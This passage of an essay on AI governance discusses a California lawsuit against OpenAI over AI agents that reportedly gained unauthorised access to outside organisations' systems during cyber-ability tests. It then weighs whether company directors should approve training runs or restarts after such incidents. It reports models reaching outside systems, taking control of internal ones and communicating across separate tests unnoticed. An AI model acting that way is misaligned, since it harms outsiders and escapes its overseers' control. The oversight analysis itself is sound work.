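OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July to understand and correct its models' behaviour. He cited the two published reports, notices to the affected organisations and stronger safeguards in its research systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Not For Private Gain, a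 critic of the company, accepts that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious.

The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general. Bonta says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. As of 17 November no court had ruled on any of the allegations. If the case goes far enough for the state to obtain internal documents, they could show whether anyone told the committee about the warnings of June and early July.

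### Whether directors should approve large training runs

The July attack is a strong reason to involve directors before a release. Training and testing can harm outsiders who never agreed to take part, and a later decision not to sell the model doesn't undo that harm. Training also creates pressure to approve a release, because by the time a model reaches the committee, the company has spent a great deal on it and managers have probably built their plans around it. The committee can refuse a proposed design or demand better isolation before the run, when doing so costs the company much less than it would afterward.

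The largest training runs are also few enough for directors to consider individually. If OpenAI began four a year and each took a director ten hours of reading and meetings, the total would be 40 hours, a little over a quarter of the roughly 150 hours that OpenAI's outside directors reported for 2022. That would be a heavy but manageable addition, whereas approving 40 runs a year would be impossible.

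But directors would have to approve a training run when they knew least about the model. They could judge the planned safeguards, but nobody can show them how a model will behave before it exists. Their approval would also go out of date as the model changed. Managers might still cite that approval after an accident, and the directors would be poor judges of what went wrong because they had agreed to the run. The committee's members are part-time and have no known staff of their own, so they would mostly be checking whether the managers' document seemed thorough.

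A vote on training runs might also have missed the July attack, which began during tests of the models' cyber abilities. OpenAI could have obtained approval for every large run that year and still resumed those tests on 7 July without asking anyone. The rule for when to involve directors should therefore depend on what could go wrong, not on whether the company calls the work training.

The objections are convincing against a vote on every run, but much less so against a vote on restarting after a serious failure. By then directors have an account of what happened and what staff have changed, and they usually have days or weeks to consider it. They don't need to know more about the technology than the engineers do, since the main questions are whether the repair has been convincingly tested and who outside the team has checked it.

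Under a workable rule, any employee on call could stop a model at once without consulting a director. If a model reached an outside system without permission, or took control of one of the company's own systems, managers would have to tell the committee within a day and get its agreement before resuming. The committee would also approve the safety case for the largest training runs and for the first internal deployment of a markedly more capable model. For everything else, it would set the rules and read a regular list of incidents, including small ones.

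This would slow the company down, sometimes for no good reason. Pauses can hold up safety research as well as commercial work, which is why OpenAI moved its safety and alignment projects into secured environments first. A deadline for the committee's answer, perhaps five days, would limit the delay. If the committee could not decide in time, the work should stay paused, because otherwise managers could get the work resumed by sending the papers late.

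Even a rule like this depends on staff recognising an escape. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents from separate tests were communicating with each other, but nobody understood at the time what it meant. The committee would have heard about it that month only if the rule had also required staff to report behaviour they could not explain.
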